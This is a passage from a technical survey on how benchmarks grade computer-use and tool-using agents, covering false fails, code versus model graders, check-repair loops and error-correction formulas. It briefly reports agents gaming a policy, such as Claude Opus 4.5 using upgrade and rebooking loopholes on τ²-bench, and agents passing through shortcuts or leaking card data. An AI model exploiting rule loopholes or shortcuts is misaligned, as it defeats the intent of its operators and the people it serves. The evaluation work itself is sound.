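A second audit, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026), covered more agents but re-examined only failures. Of 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failed, it found 16 false fails (10.7%) and 7 broken tasks (4.7%), and left another 5 undecided. In one broken OSWorld task, the agent had to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. WebArena, which matches strings and checks pages, had 5 false fails in 23 runs. WorkArena, which checks fields in business records, had none in 24, but with so few runs its true rate of false fails could still be as high as 14%.

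This audit also shows a way to save experts' time. Two language models first labelled all 150 runs independently. People then reviewed the 74 runs on which the models disagreed and a sample of 30 runs on which they agreed. The sample can reveal cases where both models made the same mistake.

An audit of failed runs can't find false passes. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports false-pass rates consistently above 20% for the graders that come with several web benchmarks. But it measured those rates against another model-based grader's verdicts, so some of the false passes may be that grader's mistakes. A tester who wants to measure both false passes and false failures should have experts judge runs that passed and runs that failed, preferably before they see the grader's verdict. If the experts confirm all of 60 randomly chosen passes, probably fewer than 5%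 of the grader's passes are false. At the pace of Vaghasiya and colleagues' experts, judging 60 passes and 60 failures would take about 22 hours.

### Claude Opus 4.5 and the basic economy ticket

Reading the log can't settle every disagreement, because experts may apply different standards. The airline policy in τ²-bench forbids changes to basic economy flights, and its grader counts refusal as the correct response. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a report on the model's abilities and safety, describes two ways the model got around this rule. Sometimes it cancelled the reservation and made a new one. At other times it upgraded the customer to a higher cabin, where the policy allowed flight changes, and then changed the flights. The policy also allowed the upgrade, and the customer could downgrade again afterwards.

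Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls the upgrade route legitimate but adds that such behaviour could count as gaming the rules in other contexts. The system card is more cautious and describes a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions.

The policy's text permitted each step the agent took. The upgrade is easiest to justify when the customer pays the higher fare and keeps the better seat, because the airline then gets something in return. If the customer downgrades again, the result is a changed basic economy booking, which the rule exists to prevent. A grader that fails every run with such an upgrade treats these two outcomes as the same.

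The better fix here is to change the policy. When Anthropic added wording that ruled out any path to a modification, the model stopped using the loopholes. With that wording, judging by the customer's standard or the airline's now gives the same verdict on whether the agent followed its instructions. Until a benchmark makes such a change, testers can report disputed tasks separately, though Anthropic advises against using the original airline tasks to compare models at all.

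### What logs show that scores don't

For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs, which cost about $40,000. They then had language models search the logs from four of the benchmarks for particular kinds of behaviour and checked a sample of the results by hand.

The most serious problem found was in an agent harness from τ-bench's official repository, which gave the agent worked examples of customer-service conversations, including some tasks from the test. Kapoor and colleagues noticed this only after they had paid for the runs. According to the leaderboard's *TAU-bench Airline* page, they removed all results from that harness in December 2025. No check on individual runs could have caught the problem, because the agent may really have done the tasks it had already seen.

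The logs also showed differences between runs with the same score. On web benchmarks, an agent that declines to answer gets zero, and so does one that leaks a user's card number. Some agents booked flights with the wrong credit card, and some passed by taking shortcuts instead of doing the work. Test writers can catch the harmful actions in later tests by listing them as forbidden events, once they have read enough logs to know what to forbid.

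Other failures began in the test setup. On three benchmarks, agents met an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file in about 40% of failed tasks. An agent can meet an obstacle and still fail for another reason, so the obstacles may not have caused all of these failures. On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, the benchmark's instructions required a blank answer when agents couldn't find the information, but the harness's instructions required an answer marked as unsuccessful. Some models therefore wrote an explanation in the answer field, which lowered their scores.

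Checking a sample of flagged logs shows how often the flags are right, but not how many obstacles the models missed, so the 40% and similar figures could be too low.

The leaderboard now offers a shorter version of τ-bench's airline test, with 26 of the original 50 tasks. The other 24 have known problems in their grading or instructions, according to the original version's *Benchmark* page. According to the shorter version's *Benchmark* page, some answer keys contained the wrong passenger details, some required cancellations that the policy forbids, and some tasks used past dates that made the requested actions impossible.

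Anthropic also treats low scores as a reason to read logs. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research. A researcher then found several faults, including a check that rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". After repairs and a switch to a less restrictive harness, the score was 95%. Because the harness also changed, the 53-point gain doesn't measure the effect of the grading errors alone.

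### OpenComputer's human comparison

In *OpenComputer*, code checks matched the human verdict on 113 of 120 tasks, and a model grader matched it on 95. The gap was smaller for individual requirements, where the code checks agreed with the human judgment 97.3% of the time and the model grader 92.2%. One misjudged requirement can turn a task's pass into a failure or the reverse, so even a low error rate on requirements can produce many wrong task verdicts.

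In one example, the agent had to type "alpha" and "beta" into neighbouring spreadsheet cells but put both words into one. The sheet looked almost right in a screenshot. A code check could read the contents of each cell, but the model grader couldn't. *OpenComputer* doesn't report how many of the code checks' seven errors were false fails and how many were false passes.

By contrast, *Back to Basics* found that when its code checks and model grader disagreed about a run, the one that passed it was usually right. A person who reviewed such runs agreed with the model grader in 34 of the 36 cases that only it had passed, and with the code in 19 of the 24 that only the code had passed. Most errors in these runs were therefore false fails. The code checks probably produced more of them, since only the model grader passed 201 runs and only the code passed 52. The authors later corrected more of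 the checks, so the finished versions may do better. Together, the two studies suggest that the quality of the checks matters at least as much as the choice between code and a model.

### Repairing checks on saved final states

The code checks in *OpenComputer* did well partly because its authors had already repaired many of them. Their repair loop works as follows:

1. A strong agent attempts an easy or medium task, and the harness saves the run and the final state.
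2. A language model examines both and gives a verdict on each requirement.
3. The code checks give their own verdicts on the same final state.
4. The system compares the verdicts and decides whether each disagreement comes from the checks or from a real failure by the agent.
5. If the checks are at fault, the system rewrites them or their documentation. It may not change the run, the state, the task or the expected outcome.
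6. The new checks run on the same saved state. The loop stops when they agree with the language model or after three rounds.

Saving the final state keeps the agent's work fixed, so any change in the verdict must come from the repair.

In one task, an agent had to import three photos into darktable, a photo program, then tag and rate them. The checks marked four of the ten requirements as failed, all about tags. The agent had added the tags, but the checks looked for them in the database file library.db, while darktable keeps tag names in data.db. One repair fixed all four. This kind of error is easy to miss when reading the check, because the code would be correct if the program stored its data where the check's author assumed.

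The checks and the language model disagreed on 159 of 450 tasks, and the authors attributed 76 of these disagreements to errors in the checks. The loop repaired 68 of the 76, including 47 in the first round. On the 120 tasks with human verdicts, the checks' agreement with people rose from 85.2% to 94.1%, so on balance the repairs improved the checks rather than just making them agree more with the model.

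But the loop counts a check as repaired when its verdict matches the language model's, so it can also copy the model's mistakes. Suppose the model misses that both words are in one spreadsheet cell and passes the run, while the check correctly fails it. If the system treats the check as wrong, it may loosen the rule until the bad run passes, and the new check will then make the same mistake every time. The loop also can't find errors that the model and the check share, and 291 of the 450 tasks had no disagreements.

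A tester can reduce this risk by having a person confirm the fault before each repair and running every new version on damaged runs that must still fail. The tester should also measure the effect of the repairs on runs that were not used to make them. In the loop that improves their grader-writing system, Zhang and colleagues kept a change only if it raised agreement with the official verdicts on a separate set of tasks. Just 4 of 32 rounds produced such a change.

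### Correcting a score for known errors

If a tester knows a grader's error rates, a formula can estimate the true success rate from the observed one. Let *p* be the true success rate, *a* the share of true successes that the grader passes and *b* the share of true failures that it rejects. The observed pass rate *q* is the sum of correct passes and false passes:

*q* = *ap* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *p*)

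Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* + *b* − 1) / (*a* + *b* − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose a grader passes 93% of true successes, rejects 97% of true failures and reports a pass rate of 70%. Then

*p* = (0.70 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.93 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.67 / 0.90 = 74.4%

In 1,000 runs, about 744 would truly succeed and 256 would truly fail. Of these, 692 successes and 8 failures would pass, for a total of 700 passes.

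The result is only as precise as the error rates. If the 93% and the 97% each came from 100 runs with expert verdicts, and the 70% came from 500 other runs, the 95% interval for the true success rate would be about 68% to 81%, which includes the uncorrected 70%. The formula can also give impossible answers near the extremes. With these error rates, an observed success rate of 95% would imply a true rate of 102%.

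The formula uses the share of true successes that the grader marks as failures. This is easy to confuse with the share of failing verdicts that are wrong, which Dong and colleagues measured. In the example, the grader fails only 7% of true successes, but these make up 17% of its failing verdicts. Using 17% instead of 7% would raise the estimate from 74% to 84%.

The formula also assumes the error rates are the same for the agents in the expert sample and the agent under test. Anthropic's system card shows how wrong this assumption can be. It gives three models' scores on τ²-bench's original airline tasks and on a version with Anthropic's corrections to faulty tasks and grading, including the treatment of the loopholes.

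| Model | Original tasks | Corrected tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% | 17.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63.0% | 77.9% | 14.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 77.4% | 7.4 points |

Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were tied on the original tasks but 10 points apart on the corrected ones. If the corrected scores are right and the original grader gave no false passes, it wrongly failed about 20% of Opus 4.5's true successes and 10% of Sonnet 4.5's. Correcting Opus 4.5's score with Sonnet 4.5's error rate would give an estimated true success rate of about 78%, which is 10 points too low. Correcting both scores with the same pair of error rates would leave the models tied, because the formula gives tied agents the same corrected score. For any grader better than chance, the formula also keeps all other scores in the same order.

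These figures are only a rough guide to the grading errors, because Anthropic changed some tasks as well as their grading, and scores vary between runs. Elsewhere, the same system card reports a score of 67.9% for Opus 4.5 on the original tasks.

Error rates differ between agents because agents work in different ways. An agent that finds unusual but valid routes will get more false fails than one that follows the expected path. Anthropic describes tasks from METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, in which the instructions asked agents to reach a certain score but the grader required them to exceed it. The grader failed agents that aimed for the stated target and passed those that ignored it and kept improving.

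To compare agents fairly, a tester can have experts judge a random sample of passes and a random sample of failures for each one. The true success rate is then the share of runs that correctly passed plus the share that wrongly failed. In the earlier example, experts would find that about 98.9% of passes and 17.4% of failures were true successes, which gives

0.70 × 0.989 + 0.30 × 0.174 = 74.4%

This method doesn't require error rates from other agents, but it takes more of the experts' time. If they find a faulty check, it is better to repair it and regrade the saved runs than to correct the average, because correcting the average leaves the wrong verdicts on individual runs unchanged.

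## Dividing the work between code checks and a model grader

Repairing a check helps only if code can express the requirement. For example, whether a message warns a customer that her fare is non-refundable depends on its meaning, and a list of approved phrases will always miss some good warnings. Many graders therefore combine code with a model. Their errors depend on which of the two checks each requirement and how they resolve disagreements between the two.

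### Assigning each requirement

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) built the 1,490 tasks in *Agents' Last Exam* from projects that professionals had already completed, such as programming a milling machine or extracting figures from company filings. They require code to score any result that can be reduced to bytes, fields, geometry, program state or the behaviour of running code. Reviewers send a task back for redesign or drop it if the only proposed way to grade it is to ask a model whether the result looks right.

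There are three reasons for this rule. Providers update their models, so a model grader's standard can shift and change the agents' ranking without anyone noticing. Broad questions often fail to distinguish a correct result from a nearly correct one. Anyone can also rerun a code check on a saved result for free. Code alone grades 93.2% of the published task types, and the rest use a model grader.

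Redesigning a task so that code can grade it can change what the task tests. Sun and colleagues reject "Design an RPG game with monsters" because it has no checkable target, and prefer a task in which the agent reproduces an existing game, so that code can compare the maps and characters. The second task is much easier to grade, but it tests copying instead of design.

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* divides the grading of a single task between code and a model. In the task, a customer asks for a quiet hotel room, away from elevators and ice machines. Code compares the final database with the expected one, in which the booking contains the request and the support ticket is solved. The model checks only whether the agent's reply says that the preference is subject to availability, because no database field records that warning and an agent could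 word it in many ways. In ThinkingBox-Bench, the benchmark built this way, the final response was the main problem in only 7.9% of failed runs, so the database comparison probably decides most verdicts.

The code check in this test may still depend on wording. The expected database contains the exact text "Quiet room away from elevators and ice machines". If the booking tool accepts free text, an agent that writes "quiet room, not near the lift or ice machine" fails even though it has done the job. It would be safer to compare the other fields with code and use the model to judge whether this field expresses the customer's request.

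The opposite mistake is to have a model grade something a program could count. *MTVA-Bench* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested the language models inside telephone agents and used a model to grade the quality of each conversation. Code can detect two of the worst problems it found. GPT-5.2 made 2,672 of its 2,765 tool calls without saying anything to the caller, who would have heard silence. In 43 of 60 Hindi conversations, Qwen3.8-27B wrote mostly in Latin script, which a Hindi speech synthesiser can't read out properly.

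A tester can assign requirements in this order:

1. Split each requirement until every part has a single answer. "Politely confirms the right flight" covers the tone, the confirmation and the flight.
2. Look for a field, file, call or count that settles the answer, and use code if there is one. If there isn't, consider a small change to the task, such as asking the agent to submit the fare in a separate field.
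3. If many wordings or designs would be acceptable, ask a model one yes-or-no question and give it the evidence it needs.
4. Have two experts judge the same sample of runs separately. If they keep disagreeing after clarifying the wording, leave those cases to people or report them separately.
5. Combine the answers with a fixed rule in code.

For the flight-booking agent, the result might look like this.

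| Requirement | Who judges it | How |
|---|---|---|
| The customer has a seat on the 9:40 flight | Code | Look up the reservation |
| The agent verified her identity before booking | Code | Compare the order of the calls in the log |
| The reply warns her that the fare is non-refundable | Model | Ask whether the reply says she can't get her money back |
| The reply contains no false promises | Code, then a model | Match amounts and codes to tool results, then ask whether each promised action has a matching call |
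| Upgrading a ticket to get round a fare rule is acceptable | People | The airline decides, and code can then enforce the decision |

Testers often skip the fourth step, but it limits how well any grader can do. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, collected requirements that experts had written for research and coding agents. They removed about 6% as ambiguous or impossible to verify, such as a demand for the "most up-to-date" information with no date attached. Two trained groups then judged the remaining 2,458 cases and agreed on 90.4% of them. A model grader that matches one person's verdicts 90% of the time on such material may be doing as well as a second person.

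### Writing a narrow question

Sun and colleagues ask a model specific questions about a piece of work and never ask it to score the whole. One question is whether a game window has an orange, sun-like circle in its top-left corner, because that circle identifies the software that made the game. Code then combines the answers into a score.

Some of their other questions are too broad. One is whether a texture's placement is "correct enough to pass", which leaves the model to set the threshold. Asking whether any seam is visible in the four test images would leave less to the model's judgment.

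A model grader can answer a different question from the one it was asked, even when that question is precise. In a condensed example from Peng and colleagues, a user asks a coding agent to paste a secret key. The agent refuses, but explains the refusal by naming a hidden rule that its instructions told it not to mention. The requirement is that the agent not quote or paraphrase those instructions, but the model grader passes the run because the key stayed secret. A code search for the rule's name would catch this violation, although it would miss a paraphrase.

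One wrong answer from the model grader can reverse the verdict on a whole run, so moving a requirement to a sound code check also removes a chance of a mistake.

### Four ways to combine the verdicts

| Design | A false pass it can let through | A false fail it can let through |
|---|---|---|
| Code first, with a model that can't overturn a failure | The checks omit a requirement, or the model misses a bad message | A faulty check rejects good work |
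| Weighted sum | A pleasant conversation makes up for a failed task | An awkward conversation sinks a completed task |
| Model given the checker's facts without its verdicts | The model reads real evidence too generously | The model reads real evidence too harshly |
| Model that infers the final state | A tool reports a change that never happened | The model overlooks a change that did happen |

In Tool-Veritas, the benchmark by Vaghasiya and colleagues, code first checks the state after every turn, and a task can pass only if all the required conditions hold. A model grader judges the rest, such as whether the agent confirmed the result adequately. An agent may correct a failed call before the turn ends, and the benchmark records these repairs separately from first-time successes.

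Sun and colleagues often use a version of this design with a graded score. For a milling program, code first checks for collisions, and any collision gives a score of 0. Otherwise the score is

0.70 × (share of the surface within 0.3 mm of the reference) + 0.30 × (share within 2 mm)

The collision check stops an agent from earning marks for a well-shaped part if making it would have wrecked the machine. Similar conditions can be harsh when no danger is involved. In a music task, an agent exported a MIDI file but apparently not the required printed score and screenshot, so it got 0 before the grader evaluated the music.

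A run has to pass both the code checks and the model grader, so the good runs wrongly failed by either one add up. If the code rejects 5% of good runs and the model rejects 5% of the good runs that remain, almost 10% of good runs fail. The benefit is that a run fails when its booking doesn't exist, even if the model would have passed it.

Mishra and colleagues score each call with a weighted sum, half for the task and half for the conversation, because a call can end in a completed booking even if the customer could hardly understand it. But with this formula, a call that earns 45 out of 100 for the task and 95 for the conversation scores 70, their provisional cut-off for success.

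The formula also affects the ranking. GPT-5.6-sol came first of seven models overall, with 73.9, but only fifth on the actions that code checked, with 63.2. A model called electron led on those actions with 70.8. So GPT-5.6-sol's lead comes from the parts that models graded. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that no blinded human comparison has confirmed those grades. They publish the separate scores, so readers can choose other weights. A weighted sum is reasonable for comparing agents that already meet the essential requirements, but it is a poor way to decide whether one booking is acceptable.

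The task half of that score itself combines code with a model. The code checks the tool calls. The model then receives the conversation, the tool results and the code's findings, but not the code's verdicts or the weight of each requirement. Withholding the verdicts makes it harder for the model to simply copy them, though some findings, such as an account number that didn't match, make the verdict obvious.

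The model grader must cite a numbered message or tool result for each judgment, and quote the relevant rule for any violation it reports. Code rejects the answer if the cited item doesn't exist or the quoted text isn't in the rules. This check catches invented evidence, but the grader can still misread real evidence.

To test the graders, Mishra and colleagues made nine pairs of calls and graded every call three times. The calls in each pair differed in one planted fault. On the four pairs about the task, the code and the model gave all 36 expected labels. The faults the model caught included a false claim of success and a missing consent. This is encouraging after Mohammadi's much smaller grader missed most invented promises, but four pairs are too few to estimate an error rate.

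Extra material can also make a model grader less accurate. *AgentJudgeBench* compares model graders' scores for sequences of tool calls with scores from a program. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro received either the correct reference sequence or one from an unrelated task. On medium and hard queries, its scores were about 6 points further from the program's with either reference than with none. Having a reference apparently affected its scores more than what the reference contained. Testers who give a model grader facts from the code checks should therefore also try it without them.

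Proxy State-Based Evaluation, the method of Chuang and colleagues, has a model infer the state instead of using a real database. In a sample of 50 intermediate states, most human annotators judged 92% correct. The method is most exposed to misleading tool replies. If a tool reports a refund it never made, the inferred state will include the refund and the run can pass.

The agreement of more than 90% that Chuang and colleagues report between people and model graders doesn't apply to every question. On whether the agent completed the goal, which matters most here, the figure was 82.7%. It was 94.7% for each of two easier questions, about whether the simulated user or the simulated tools had invented facts. They describe these figures as the share of 50 conversations on which two experts and the model all agreed, so disagreements between the experts also lower them. (No whole number of conversations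 out of 50 gives 82.7%, so the actual calculation may have been different.)

The choice of grader model also affected the scores. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader, all five agents scored 5 to 12 points lower than in the original set-up, but their ranking stayed the same. The method is therefore useful for comparing versions of an agent under one fixed grader, but it gives much weaker support for an absolute claim, such as that an agent completes 86% of its tasks.

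### Tool-Veritas against expert verdicts

Vaghasiya and colleagues ran six agents on 70 Tool-Veritas tasks and compared the benchmark's verdicts with those of experts. The verdicts matched in 401 of 420 runs (95.5%). In the other 19, the benchmark marked a successful run as a failure.

| Agent | Passes by the benchmark | Passes by the experts | False fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66 | 66 | 0 |
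| MiniMax-M3 | 62 | 66 | 4 |
| GLM-5 | 62 | 64 | 2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 61 | 64 | 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58 | 64 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 | 41 | 4 |
| All | 346 | 365 | 19 |

The strongest result is that the benchmark rejected all 55 runs that the experts rejected. None of its 346 passes was an error, so the false share of passes is probably below 1% for similar agents and tasks. A grader that passed every run would have agreed with the experts 86.9% of the time, which makes the overall agreement less impressive than it sounds. Vaghasiya and colleagues also tested their own benchmark, and they don't report whether the experts judged the runs before seeing its verdicts.

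The false fails changed the ranking. The benchmark put GLM-5 four tasks ahead of GPT-4o-mini, but the experts passed 64 runs by each. It also showed a four-task gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M3, which the experts scored equally. This doesn't show that the checks are harder on certain agents, because false fails would be spread this unevenly roughly one time in seven even if every agent had the same 5% risk of a false fail on a good run.

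These results provide little evidence about the value of adding a model, because the model failed only two of the 348 runs that the code had passed. The code must therefore have caused at least 17 of the 19 false fails, and it also made nearly all the correct rejections. Vaghasiya and colleagues don't report how many tasks included a requirement that the model had to judge. A benchmark in which tone or explanation mattered more could give quite different results.

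The model can't overturn a failure, so it could not have passed the good runs that the code rejected, but it could still flag them. About a quarter of the benchmark's failing verdicts (19 of 74) were wrong. At the pace of the same researchers' earlier audit, an expert could read all 74 runs in about 13 hours. If a model first picked out the failures that looked like good work, the expert could start with those and repair any faulty checks. The official score would change only after a person confirmed the error.

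### The case for model graders

On some tasks, a model grader almost always agrees with code. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) tested web agents on 231 goals across six versions of three websites, each version with a different design. Code grades the final answers for 229 goals, and a model grades the other two because they require subjective comparison. On one set of runs, the code and GPT-5.1 agreed 99.87% of the time, or one disagreement in roughly 760 runs.

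This was an easy test, though. The agent had a human-refined plan and the desired outcome, and it succeeded 98.57% of the time, so a grader that passed every run would have scored almost as well. Both graders also compared the agent's final answer with a reference answer, so neither had to check what the agent had done. The result shows that a model can replace code for comparing short answers, but not that it can verify that an agent made a booking.

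Better evidence comes from a random sample of 200 benchmark runs, on which a person and the model agreed 98.5% of the time. In a separate set of test answers, the model made one error. It rejected three correct purchase codes because they were in a different order from the reference, though nobody had asked for a particular order. Anyone writing a code check has to specify whether order matters, which makes this mistake easier to avoid.

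The case for using a model grader is stronger when the grader can look things up. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, a grader that fetched its own evidence did far better than one that read only the agent's response. If the booking agent changes an existing reservation instead of making a new one, a model that can query the database can find the customer on the right flight and pass the run. It can use the same exact records that make code checks accurate, but it isn't tied to the steps the test's author expected.

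More evidence also means more material that can mislead the grader. Brown and colleagues' graders could inspect databases and files, yet a single false sentence about an expert's verdict still led them to reverse many correct judgments. Mishra and colleagues respond to this risk by giving each grader only what it needs for its decision. The two approaches can be combined by letting the model query the records but withholding the agent's closing message and anyone else's opinion. The tester should give the model a read-only copy of the final state and save its queries so that an expert can repeat them. A query that repeatedly settles the same requirement can become a code check.

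### Why the published figures can't be ranked

The 77% to 82% that *AgentJudgeBench* reports for its six model graders on hard queries without a reference answer is a measure of how close two sets of scores are. It doesn't mean that the graders got about a fifth of the runs wrong. A program scores four aspects of the agent's planned calls: the choice of tools, the argument names, the order and the coverage of the request. The model scores the same aspects as 0, 0.5 or 1. For each aspect,

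match = 1 − |program's score − model's score|

and the benchmark averages the matches. If the program gives 0.75 and the model gives 1, the match is 0.75.

The program compares the calls with one reference sequence, so a model grader that rightly accepts another route loses marks. In a check of 120 hard cases, a human annotator agreed with the program on 92.7% of the scores, but on only 82.5% of those for arguments, because the program marked down extra arguments that the tools allowed. The model graders also saw only the request, the tool descriptions and the planned calls, not tool results or the final state.

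The hard-query figures depend much more on the agent than on the grader. Averaged over the five agents, the six graders all fall between about 78% and 80%. The narrow range is not a fixed limit on what models can do, since the figures for individual combinations of grader and agent run from 69.0% to 84.6%. The agent matters so much partly because the instructions made full marks the default. A grader that always gave full marks would get a match equal to the agent's average score from the program, so graders that lean towards full marks look better on strong agents and worse on weak ones. When the researchers made half marks the default, the match rose by 4 to 6 points for the two weakest agents and by at most 1 point for the others. The difficulty of the queries seems to explain most of what remains.

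Peng and colleagues' benchmark, RuVerBench, gives a more direct measure by comparing model graders with human labels, one requirement at a time. It reports balanced accuracy, which averages the share of met requirements the grader accepts and the share of unmet ones it rejects. The best model scored 94.7 on research reports and 89.4 on the logs of coding agents. Human annotators scored 94.5 and 90.5 against the final labels, so the best models were about as reliable as one trained person.

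That level of performance depends on the material and the model. The coding logs were about seven times as long as the reports, and most graders did worse on them. On tool-use requirements, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1, although Sonnet did better on planning requirements. Peng and colleagues also found that checking several requirements in one prompt saves money but lowers accuracy, and that each vote added to a majority vote helps less than the one before.

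The next table shows how much the reported figures differ in what they measure.

| Source | Figure | Compared with | Main evidence for the grader | Score for passing everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ishmam and Marino | 99.87% | Code checks | Final answer and reference answer | At least 98.5% |
| Vaghasiya and colleagues | 95.5% | Experts | State, plus a model for some requirements | 86.9% |
| Chuang and colleagues | 82.7% | Two experts | Whole run, inferred state and expected state | Not reported |
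| *AgentJudgeBench* | 77% to 82% | Program's scores | Request, tool descriptions and planned calls | The agent's average score from the program |
| Peng and colleagues | 94.7 and 89.4 | Human labels | Report or log, and one requirement | 50 |

The last column is enough to show that these scores can't be used for a ranking. A grader that accepted every *TIMEWARP* run would score higher than the best model did on RuVerBench. To choose between a code check, a model grader and a combination, a tester needs to try all of them on the same runs with the same expert verdicts. The sample should include plenty of failures, which are scarce when the agent is good. Even with 50 failed runs, an estimate that a grader catches 90% of failures has a margin of error of about plus or minus 8 points.
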